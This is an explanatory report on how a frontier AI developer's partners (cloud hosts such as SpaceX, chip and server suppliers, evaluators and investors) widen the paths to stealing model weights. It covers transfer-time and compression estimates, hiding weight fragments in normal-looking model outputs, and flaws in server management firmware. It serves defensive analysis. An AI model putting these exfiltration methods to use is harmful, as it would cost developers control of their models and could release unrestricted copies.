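# How the partners of frontier AI developers affect the security of model weights

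## Model weights and the outside parties that can reach them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns from data during training, and a computer needs them to run the model. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time, and their developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of these developers rent machines from cloud companies. All of them buy hardware, answer to funders, pay contractors to write and grade training examples, and let outside experts test unreleased models. A partner is any outside party whose role gives it some access to a developer's models, machines, data or plans. Partners differ greatly in how close they get to the weights.

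### Why a copy is enough

Training a frontier model takes far more computing, data and skill than running one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists only two things that a thief with the weights would still need. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The other is the architecture, the layout of the model's calculations, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. By comparison, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

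The developer also loses control over how people use a copy. When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can filter their requests, keep logs and close accounts. It can do none of this when a copy runs on someone else's machine. Many safeguards are part of the weights, and whoever obtains the weights could remove these safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out.

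The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because RAND had already counted one leak, arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that most attacks they knew of by well-funded states had never become public.

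### Stored, in transit and in use

Like other data, weights exist in three states. At rest, they are files on a disk. In transit, they travel over a network, for instance from a developer's storage to a distant data centre. In use, they are in the working memory of the machine that runs the model. Encryption routinely protects data at rest and in transit but traditionally has not protected data in use, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, a technical guide from a company that sells models to businesses.

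A model produces an answer by multiplying its input by the weights, layer after layer, and the processor has to read the numbers it multiplies. For this reason, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the developer Anthropic, treats full decryption of the weights as a requirement. Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating on numbers while they stay encrypted, would remove the need, but the two companies judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI.

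To start serving a model, a server fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key, decrypts them and copies them into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run the model's calculations. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that a single deployment may answer millions of requests with the same weights loaded the whole time. During training the weights keep changing, and developers confine them to a few closely managed clusters. Serving puts copies of the finished weights on many more machines, often in other companies' buildings.

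This gives the host, the partner that owns or operates the machines on which the weights run, a special position. A host doesn't need to break the encryption on the stored file, because the developer's own software decrypts the weights on the host's hardware. According to Jain and colleagues, the developer keeps control of the software but gives up physical control of the machine. Cohere's *Security Model* states that the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory" unless confidential computing isolates the running model from the machine's operator. Jain and colleagues estimate that most serving still ran without that protection in mid-2026.

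Host staff who can read memory won't necessarily do so. Contracts, access rules and audits restrain them, and a dishonest technician would still have to find the right machines and get the data out undetected. But the host runs most of these controls, and the developer has limited means of checking them.

### How long a copy takes to send

Model weights are large, which is one of the few facts that favour the defender. The biggest models of mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, or learned numbers, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second, 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit a second, and 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second.

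Developers try to use the large size of model weights to help protect them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025, describes early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the company's weights. An attempt to send out terabytes would show up as unusual traffic, which security systems could then block.

However, a popular model has to send out a lot of data in ordinary use. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day, and a frontier model is about the same size. A terabyte a day averages 93 megabits a second, so ordinary use already requires close to the speed of the slowest link in the example. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who hides pieces of the weights inside normal-looking answers. By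 the paper's calculations, the attacker could extract a 1-terabyte model in about a day, or in more than 200 days if a separate server checked the answers using the paper's method.

A thief could shrink the file well below 2 terabytes, because ordinary compression must leave a model quick to run, while a thief can accept a slow and costly restoration afterwards. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small open model about sixteenfold, and it lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard knowledge test. The same ratio would cut the example file to 125 gigabytes and the transfer time from 27 minutes to less than two. The researchers think a hundredfold reduction may be possible. But the models they restored and tested had only 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the evidence that larger models compress further is mainly how closely the compressed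 weights match the originals.

Transfer time is a weak defence against a partner with fast links. A host routinely loads whole models onto servers, so one more copy inside its own network might go unnoticed. The developer's limits on outgoing data work only at exits it controls. Brown and colleagues' calculations exclude an attacker with physical access, who could carry the weights away on a drive.

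### Five kinds of partner

Access depth describes how close a partner gets to the weights. The deepest form is a readable copy, which a customer or partner would have if it ran the model on its own premises without protection for the weights. The next is control of the machines that process the weights, which yields a readable copy if someone extracts the contents of memory. Query access lets a partner send the model questions and see its answers, but gives no direct access to the weights. The shallowest form is access to information and credentials, such as documents, plans, source code and passwords.

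Even shallow access can do damage. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), some technical know-how can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, unlike model weights, which can take up terabytes. A password may also lead to deeper access.

| Partner | Role | Usual access depth |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosts | Own or operate the machines that train and serve models | The machines that process the weights |
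| Chip and server suppliers | Design, build, update and repair the hardware | The same machines, indirectly, through components, built-in software and repairs |
| Data-labelling contractors and other service vendors | Write and grade training examples; supply business software | Queries to the model, or information and credentials only |
| Outside and government evaluators | Test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Queries, often with pre-release access (use of a model before it is public) |
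| Investors | Provide money and sometimes hold rights over the company | Information only |

A partner may rank higher or lower in the table depending on its agreement with the developer. One company can also belong in several rows, such as a cloud company that designs its own chips and owns part of the developer whose models it hosts.

### Theft, unauthorised use and imitation

A "breach" at an AI company can mean theft of model weights, unauthorised use of a model, or exposure of business data. In a theft, someone obtains the weights themselves, and the developer cannot take them back. In unauthorised use, someone queries a model without permission, perhaps with a stolen password or through a partner's account. The weights stay where they were, and the developer can end the intrusion by cancelling the access. Many breaches expose only business data, such as emails or customer records. The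 *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one, an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems, alongside its statement that no theft of weights had come to light.

A company can imitate another developer's model by collecting its answers in bulk and training its own model on them, a practice usually called distillation. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fake accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, as Just Security reported. The NSA, CISA and FBI later described a wider pattern in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies and said that the requests had gone through cloud providers and resellers as well as the developers' own services. Partners can thus create more opportunities for imitation without anyone gaining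 access to the weights.

Imitating a model overlaps slightly with stealing its weights. RAND includes mimicry of a model among the threats to its weights, and Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues that recovered a model's exact final layer through queries alone. Brown and colleagues note, however, that one layer is a small part of a model and that models trained on another model's answers typically perform well below the original.

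### How to judge a partner

How much a partner weakens the protection of model weights depends on how deep its access goes, how many people and sites have that access, what resources an attacker would need to exploit it, and whether the developer would notice.

The depth of access determines the worst possible outcome. The number of people and sites with access matters because an attacker could bribe or impersonate any authorised person, or break into any site. Some experts whom RAND interviewed held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Developers' own staff can also add to the number of places that hold weights. Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, said that researchers at some developers still kept weights on their own laptops.

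The cost of an attack is easy to overestimate. RAND observes that states reuse their hacking tools, so attacking one more target costs them far less than the whole operation would cost a newcomer. A partner that serves several developers also offers an attacker more for the same effort.

Copying model weights leaves the original file untouched, so a theft could go unnoticed, as SecurityWeek remarked in 2024. If the copying takes place on a partner's machines, the partner may hold the only logs that would reveal it. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a leak from thousands of servers at once may finish before any person can react, that one lasting days or weeks gives the developer time to respond, and that one lasting years may deliver an obsolete model.

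### Security levels and the least protected holder

RAND grades the protection of weights on five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each matched to a stronger attacker. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs, and one at SL2 most opportunistic attacks by professionals. One at SL3 can likely also stop criminal syndicates and insiders, whose authorised positions give them access. SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by the world's leading hacking institutions, typically state ones. SL5 is meant to stop most of their top-priority operations, but RAND considered it out of reach in 2024.

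A developer's own security level does not determine how safe the weights are if others hold copies. Suppose a developer and two partners each have a readable copy, and an attack succeeds one time in a hundred against the developer, one in a hundred against the first partner and one in ten against the second. An attacker who can choose will try the second partner, so the chance of theft is 10%. If the developer improves its own security so that an attack on it succeeds only one time in a thousand, the chance is still 10%. Against an attacker who tries all three independently, the improvement lowers the risk only from 11.8% to 11.0%. RAND also points out that if a less secure copy exists, a thief can take the weights however secure the rest of the system is.

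This reasoning assumes that the attacker can tell which party is weakest and can reach the weights through that party. A careless contractor is an easy target, but compromising one doesn't help the attacker reach the weights if it has no copy of them and no useful passwords.

The developer may itself be the least secure holder of its weights. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, estimated informally in May 2025 that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, with some much lower. RAND notes that organisations gain a range of protections simply by using modern cloud providers. Moving weights to a good host can therefore make them safer from outsiders, but the host's staff might then be able to take them.

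## What contracts and filings show about cloud hosts and hardware suppliers

Developers rarely publish their contracts with hosts, but securities law makes some of the terms public by requiring companies that sell shares to the public to describe their large obligations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026, describes such obligations for the machines used for its Claude models, and several of its suppliers have also filed documents. These filings are written for investors, so they tend to be more exact about sums and dates than about who may access servers or hold keys.

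### Anthropic's hosts

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's main cloud hosts, and all three own shares in it. Anthropic owes each of them a minimum amount whether or not it uses the machines. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the three minimums totaled $276 billion after an amendment in early November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts all of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. The table lists some of the published agreements.

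| Host | Published size | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029, with earlier exits for both sides |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion of purpose-built sites | Not announced |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Seven years |

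*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft early only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right. If Anthropic lost confidence in the security of one of these hosts, it could move its weights elsewhere, but it would have to keep paying for computing capacity it no longer used unless the security failure counted as such a breach.

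Most of the capacity is still to come. Anthropic's May 2026 announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, mentions an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of computing and another with Google and the chip company Broadcom for 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027. Together they could provide more than thirty times the capacity of the 300-megawatt SpaceX site in the same announcement. The number of machines that hold readable weights is likely to grow accordingly.

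*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and assigns work among them with its own software. Each family of chips has its own firmware, drivers and security features, so Anthropic can't design one form of protection and apply it everywhere.

The list of hosts is also longer than any single filing shows. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named each other in only four of the eighteen relationships. Akamai told its shareholders about its contract with Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai. The cloud company CoreWeave described its deal in press releases and an investor presentation, but neither side's filings included it.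 In *AI*, Parekh (2026) adds two smaller cloud companies, Lambda and Nscale, from a draft of the prospectus.

Cape Fear Advisors found that suppliers mostly name Anthropic when the contract is large compared with their own revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, refers only to "a private company". Disclosure rules suit shareholders, but contract size is a poor guide to the risk to model weights, because a host with one small cluster may process the same complete model as a host with fifty large ones.

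A contract for computing capacity also doesn't prove that the hardware holds frontier weights. Anthropic may use some sites only for experiments, data processing or smaller models, and the contract sums and dates don't show which sites those are.

Anthropic is meanwhile moving towards dedicated sites. Forlini reports that under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and then manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Fluidstack, a data-centre company, is building custom sites for Anthropic in Texas and New York, according to Converge Digest. Anthropic has more control over these sites, but other companies' staff still work in them.

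The machines may instead belong to a leasing company. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a company called AI XPV Platform, which borrows money to buy racks of TPUs, with the racks as collateral, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stopped paying, lenders would have a claim on hardware that had processed Anthropic's model weights, and someone would need to make sure Anthropic had wiped the storage before the racks changed hands.

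### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI went from one outside cloud host to at least five during 2025. Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider until January, when the two companies loosened the arrangement. By the end of the year, OpenAI had announced contracts with CoreWeave worth up to $22.4 billion and one with Amazon worth $38 billion over seven years. It had also added Google Cloud as a supplier, was using Oracle's machines at the first site of its Stargate project, in Abilene, Texas, and had promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft. The list of hosts has probably grown since.

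Google DeepMind's host is its parent company, Google, rather than a separate cloud company. Google designs the TPUs that train and serve the Gemini models and runs the data centres that hold them, though it still buys parts from outside and employs many people with physical access to the machines. DeepMind's main exposure to outside hosts comes from customers who want Gemini on their own premises.

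### A rival developer as host

SpaceX competes with Anthropic through SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which it owns and which develops the Grok models. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. SpaceXAI had built the site in 2024 to train Grok. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that training had already moved to Colossus 2 by the time of the announcement.

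SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in its prospectus. According to the passage reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 as the machines came into use, and either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion. According to the same passage, the deal had expanded from Colossus 1 to both sites, and SpaceX, a competitor of Anthropic, was training its next model, Grok 5, at the second.

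The terms have changed twice since. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces them through the filings. SpaceX's final prospectus in June listed about 325,000 GPUs and terms that barred termination notice during the first three months. By October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything. The 90-day exit remained, but neither side could use it until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

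The published terms contain very little about security. The one sentence on it in Anthropic's announcement is about expansion abroad, for which the company looks for democratic countries where the supply chain for its computing "will be secure". The announcement doesn't specify who administers the servers at Colossus, who holds the keys, when SpaceX's technicians may enter, or whether the chips use confidential computing. The passage in SpaceX's prospectus covers the sites, the price and termination.

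The contracts themselves may well be stricter. In May, the US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing them. SpaceX replied that it didn't have to, because they were ordinary business and it didn't depend on them. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the claim that it didn't depend on the contracts rested on their short exit clause. That clause, which SpaceX wanted for commercial flexibility, therefore also helped keep any security terms private.

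Musk also wrote in a reply on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The press release didn't include such a clause, and it's unclear whether the contract does (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). Taking the machines back would mainly threaten Anthropic's service to its customers. It would threaten the weights only if SpaceX locked Anthropic out while the servers were still running, because the decrypted weights would then remain in memory under SpaceX's sole control. With 90 days' notice, Anthropic could shut the servers down itself, delete its files and destroy the keys.

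A rival has more use for stolen weights than most thieves because it already has the chips to run them and engineers who could study how the model works. But SpaceX earned 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion, from a customer it calls "Customer B", which Bloomberg later reported was Anthropic. A proven theft would end that income and put off other prospective tenants. An individual employee, or an outsider who breaks into SpaceX's systems, is a more plausible thief than the company itself, because neither would weigh the company's lost revenue.

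Anthropic already competes with its cloud hosts, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop models. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies might "gain insight" into its business and computing needs. A host can get this kind of business data without reading any weights, because it can see how many machines a tenant rents, how busy they are and how much traffic leaves them.

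SpaceX stands out more for its inexperience as a host than for its rivalry. Its *S-1/A* describes its AI business as "recently formed, still being integrated". RAND says that organisations gain protections by moving to a modern cloud provider, but this depends on the years such providers have spent securing other people's data, and a newcomer has to earn the same confidence. The short schedule makes that harder, because Anthropic expected access to the more than 220,000 GPUs within a month of the announcement. That leaves little time to inspect a site of that size, unless checks had begun during the negotiations.

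Anthropic said that the new capacity at Colossus 1 would serve Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, so finished models have to run there. If one copy of a model took up 64 GPUs, the site could hold more than 3,400 copies at once, and a thief would need to steal only one to get the weights.

### Who controls the machines

"Hosting" covers several arrangements, which give the host very different powers. The table shows the usual division, though individual contracts vary.

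| Form of hosting | Operating system | Keys | Building | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machines in a shared data centre | Developer | Developer, often through the host's key management system | Host | Host |
| Dedicated site | Developer | Developer | Landlord or site operator | Site operator or hardware supplier |
| A cloud company's own model-serving product | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
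| Customer's or government's premises | Customer, or a sealed system from the supplier | Customer, unless only approved hardware can obtain them | Customer | Customer or supplier |

Cloud companies rent out virtual machines and whole servers. Most customers rent a virtual machine, a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer. It runs on the host's hypervisor, software that can normally read the virtual machine's memory. A customer who rents a whole server, known as a bare-metal server, installs the operating system directly on it, without the host's hypervisor. The host still controls the firmware, the remote-management system and the room where the server is kept.

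At a dedicated site, the developer can ask for its own fences, cameras and network, and can bar other tenants. It can also require the operator to escort every technician. Anthropic has one of these advantages at Colossus 1, because it uses the whole site and no other tenant has machines there. But SpaceX designed the building for itself and still runs it.

The developer gives up the most control when a cloud company sells the model under its own product name. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its model-serving product, describes accounts that Amazon operates for each model developer. Amazon copies the developer's model and software into these accounts, which the developer cannot access. This restriction is meant to keep customers' prompts and the model's answers from the developer, but it also prevents the developer from monitoring the machines that hold its weights, so it has to rely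 on Amazon to notice a theft. Google's Vertex AI also offers outside developers' models as a service that Google manages.

A model's availability on Microsoft's Foundry doesn't show whether Microsoft holds its weights. Microsoft has the weights of OpenAI's models because it hosts them in its own cloud. When Claude joined Foundry in November 2025, however, the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, according to Anthropic's documentation. Microsoft handled billing and access, and passed customers' requests to Anthropic. Anthropic may have changed this arrangement since.

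A developer can own its encryption keys without fully controlling access to its weights. If it stores the keys in the host's key management system, the developer sets the rules for their use, but the host runs the service that enforces those rules. Keeping the keys elsewhere would let the developer stop new servers from loading the weights, but would not affect servers that had already decrypted them.

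### Copies on a customer's premises

Some customers want the model on their own premises, usually because their data is secret. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons design laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists at two other US weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network.

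Such a laboratory is among the better places to leave a copy of the weights. Guards control the site, staff hold security clearances, and a classified network has no ordinary internet connection that could carry terabytes out. But OpenAI can't monitor the model there as it would on its own service, and it depends on the laboratory to report anything that goes wrong. The copy may also remain after the project ends unless someone checks that the laboratory has deleted it.

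Commercial customers can have similar installations that are less well guarded. In April 2025 Google announced that companies and governments could use its Distributed Cloud product to run Gemini in their own data centres, even without any connection to Google. Google said the system would use Nvidia's confidential computing to protect the model and the customer's data.

On-premises copies also become harder to manage as their number grows, because the model must be delivered, updated and removed separately at each isolated installation. A cloud host can replace a model across thousands of servers at once.

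### What hardware suppliers touch

Chip, server and network suppliers seldom work with weights directly, but their products handle the weights at every step. Firmware, the software built into a component, starts before the operating system, so malicious firmware can interfere with whatever the developer installs on top. Manufacturers sign their firmware to prove that it's genuine, but anyone who steals a manufacturer's signing key could produce updates that machines accept.

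Drivers let the operating system control a chip, and the GPU's driver helps move decrypted weights into the GPU's memory. Network equipment carries data between servers, including the weights when a server loads a model. Encryption hides the data from that equipment if the developer uses it inside the cluster as well as on outside links.

Most servers also contain a second, smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. Technicians use it to restart a server, view its screen or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main processor is off. In a building with tens of thousands of servers, this saves them many trips to individual machines. But anyone who takes over a controller gains much of the control they would have with physical access to the server.

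Researchers have found serious flaws in server management controllers. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed that attackers could bypass the login of MegaRAC, management software from AMI that several server makers build into their products. In June, CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. In September, the security company Binarly described two flaws in the controllers of Supermicro servers that let an attacker with administrator access bypass the signature check and install malicious firmware. Such firmware can remain even after the operating system is reinstalled.

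Supermicro supplied servers for Colossus, but those machines may not have had the flaws, or may have been patched. Neither disclosure involved a theft of weights. An attacker would still need to reach the management network, which careful operators keep separate from the internet, and then get from the controller to the data in memory.

Repairs bring suppliers into even closer contact with the hardware that holds model weights. If 1% of the GPUs at Colossus 1 needed hands-on work each year, technicians would handle about six a day. A GPU's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but a drive keeps its data, so a faulty drive returned to the manufacturer under warranty could carry weights out of the building. Operators who handle sensitive data therefore either encrypt every drive or pay to destroy the broken ones. Replacement parts are also a risk because they can arrive with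 altered firmware.

A flaw in a supplier's product, such as a widely used GPU driver, may expose machines at Microsoft, SpaceX and CoreWeave at once, whereas a host that leaves a data centre door unlocked exposes only that site. Using more hosts doesn't reduce this risk if they all buy the same equipment. Because Anthropic uses several types of chip, one flaw can affect less of its fleet, but a thief needs to compromise only one type to steal the weights.

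### Why developers use so many hosts

Developers spread their work across several hosts mainly because no single host can supply enough machines. Morningstar reports that Anthropic had to ration access to Claude before the SpaceX deal. Anthropic's main hosts also need chips for their own AI products and could put those first, which Forlini found listed as a risk in the prospectus. Other suppliers give Anthropic alternatives and some bargaining power. Some business customers also need their data processed in a particular country, so Anthropic's expansion with Amazon includes capacity in Asia and Europe.

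Shortages of computing are expensive. According to Rijo, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on computing under short-term commitments, which cost far more than its multi-year contracts, and named this as a main cause of its operating loss. Short contracts also make security harder, because the developer has less time to inspect a site, less reason to rebuild it, and more storage to wipe each time it leaves one.

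The risk of theft depends on how many sites hold the weights. Suppose each site had a 1% chance of a successful theft in a given year. If those chances were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 3% with three sites and about 11% with twelve. Real sites differ in how secure they are, though, so replacing a poorly secured host with a better one would lower the risk even if the number of sites stayed the same.

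A developer could train and test its most capable models at a few closely controlled sites and serve older or smaller ones from the rest. Anthropic's software for distributing work already chooses between hosts based on cost and availability, so it could in principle factor in their security too. But customers pay for the newest models, and the machines that a developer rents in a hurry are often the ones it needs to serve those models.

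## What contracts and filings show about investors

Several of the companies that rent servers to Anthropic also own part of it, and Microsoft is both a host and a large shareholder of OpenAI. But owning shares is separate from running servers. An ordinary investor gets financial reports and sometimes a board seat, and neither gives it access to the weights.

### What investors are entitled to know

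Large investors in a private company usually sign an investors' rights agreement with it. Under the standard form in American venture capital, the company sends them annual and quarterly accounts and a budget for the coming year. They may also visit its offices, look through its books and question its managers at reasonable times. The company can generally refuse information to competitors and withhold trade secrets, which include model weights. Investors do not need the weights to value their shares.

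Some investors also choose a director or send an observer to board meetings. A director votes, owes legal duties to the company and can ask for almost any of its records. An observer usually gets the same board papers as a director but has no vote, and often has no duties to the company beyond a confidentiality agreement. Boards discuss release dates, large contracts and security failures, but they don't need to handle the weights.

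Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, lets even shareholders without a special agreement inspect company records for a proper purpose. In 2025 the state narrowed this right, mainly to formal records such as minutes, board papers and annual accounts.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists an investors' rights agreement among the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed in October 2026. In agreements of this type, investors' rights to see accounts and make inspections usually end when the company lists its shares on a stock exchange, because it then has to publish its results. Anthropic's commercial contracts with the same investors continue after a listing.

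### How investors' papers could help a thief

Investors' documents can help a thief find a way to the weights faster. A list of suppliers shows which companies to attack. A construction budget shows when a new site will open, which may be before its guards and software are fully in place. A release plan shows when the developer will copy a new model onto thousands of servers, and the names of the engineers who run those servers would help someone bribe or impersonate them.

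Investors also share these papers. If 50 investors each send a quarterly report to ten people, 500 mailboxes hold a copy. Insight Partners, a New York investment firm, disclosed in 2025 that an attacker had used deception to get into its systems and had taken information about its funds, staff and the companies it had invested in. The firm invested in Anthropic later that year. An attack on an ordinary investor is unlikely to yield more than this kind of business and personal data.

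### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology

A licence to use technology can give an investor much more access than a right to information. Microsoft has had such a licence from OpenAI for years. OpenAI (2025) set out new terms in October 2025, when Microsoft held about 27% of the restructured company. Some of these terms depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI (2026) announced a revision to the terms on 27 April 2026.

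| Technology | October 2025 terms | April 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Research methods | Until a panel of experts confirms AGI, or through 2030 if that comes first | No change announced |
| Weights, architecture, and code for running and fine-tuning models | Microsoft keeps its rights | No separate change announced |
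| Consumer hardware | Excluded | No change announced |

In the October terms, OpenAI defines "research IP" (intellectual property) as the confidential methods used to develop its models, and leaves weights out of that definition. OpenAI adds that Microsoft keeps its rights to the items outside it, so the earlier end date for research methods doesn't apply to weights. Microsoft's rights to the weights presumably last until 2032, as they do for models in general.

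It is less clear whether Microsoft may obtain the weights of models that OpenAI never releases, and if so, until when. OpenAI counts models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research IP, but also says that research IP excludes weights. A thief would probably value such a model most, because no one outside OpenAI can use it by ordinary means.

Microsoft already has the weights of the OpenAI models it hosts, so the licence matters mainly for what it lets Microsoft do with them. The technicians who keep a host's servers running seldom have a reason to open the model, but a licensee's researchers may need a readable copy to study it, alter it or build on it. The October terms let Microsoft use OpenAI's technology in its own attempt at AGI, within limits on computing power. When more teams have a legitimate reason to hold the weights, it is harder to spot someone who doesn't.

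The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reports that Microsoft kept its 27% stake after the April revision. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, and because Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, OpenAI can license its technology to others. That helps competition, but it could also increase the number of companies that hold OpenAI's weights.

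### The FTC's look inside three partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, can order companies to hand over private documents for a study even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. Its staff read contracts, strategy papers and meeting notes that the companies supplied up to September 2024. The resulting report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), remains the fullest public account of what large investors received along with their shares.

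It is still hard to tell who received what. To protect trade secrets, the staff removed names and blacked out many passages, so a typical finding concerns "at least one" partnership without identifying it. The staff collected the evidence to study competition and hardly considered theft. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, supported the study only in part.

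According to the FTC, more than one partnership between a cloud company and an AI developer gave the cloud company access to core technology, such as models, training methods and source code, in some cases with rights to test or sell it. One company's early plans for joint work included sharing "pretraining algorithmic insights", meaning knowledge of how to run the first and largest stage of training. At least one arrangement let the partners place engineers in each other's teams, and a respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology.

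The study lists generative AI models among the things that partners shared, but it doesn't distinguish copies of the weights from permission to query a model. At least one cloud company could collect the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them, which is distillation with the developer's consent. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was more explicit in 2023, saying that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

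Developers also shared a lot of business data with their cloud partners. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue and customer numbers, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. A cloud company called its partnership a "crystal ball" for future AI infrastructure needs. At least one cloud company also received advance notice of important decisions.

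Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. After it gave up the seat, a spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, which would hold regular meetings with its main stakeholders. Removing an investor's board observer therefore does little if the investor still gets the same information another way.

Since the study, cloud providers have invested more in AI developers and formed new partnerships with them. The FTC put Google's investment in Anthropic at $2.55 billion and Amazon's at $8 billion. By November 2026, Google had invested about $33 billion and Amazon about $18 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic. In February 2026, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium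 chips (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Amazon may therefore own shares in two rival developers while processing the weights of both.

### What Anthropic told its own investors

Anthropic's October filing describes a share structure that limits investors' influence. Co-founders control 50.1% of the general vote through a single special share, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. Class N shares, which carry no votes, belong mainly to what Anthropic calls "strategic business partners". At the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares.

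An investor that loses its vote can still have information about the company. In the final prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. It calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Between January and September 2026, Anthropic earned roughly 44% of its revenue from sales that went through the three companies' online stores for cloud customers. Through these sales, the companies see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and they would still see them if they sold all their shares.

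These warnings concern competition more than theft. The Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports a broader warning that Anthropic's models could develop too fast for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. If that happened, the company could also fall behind in protecting the weights.

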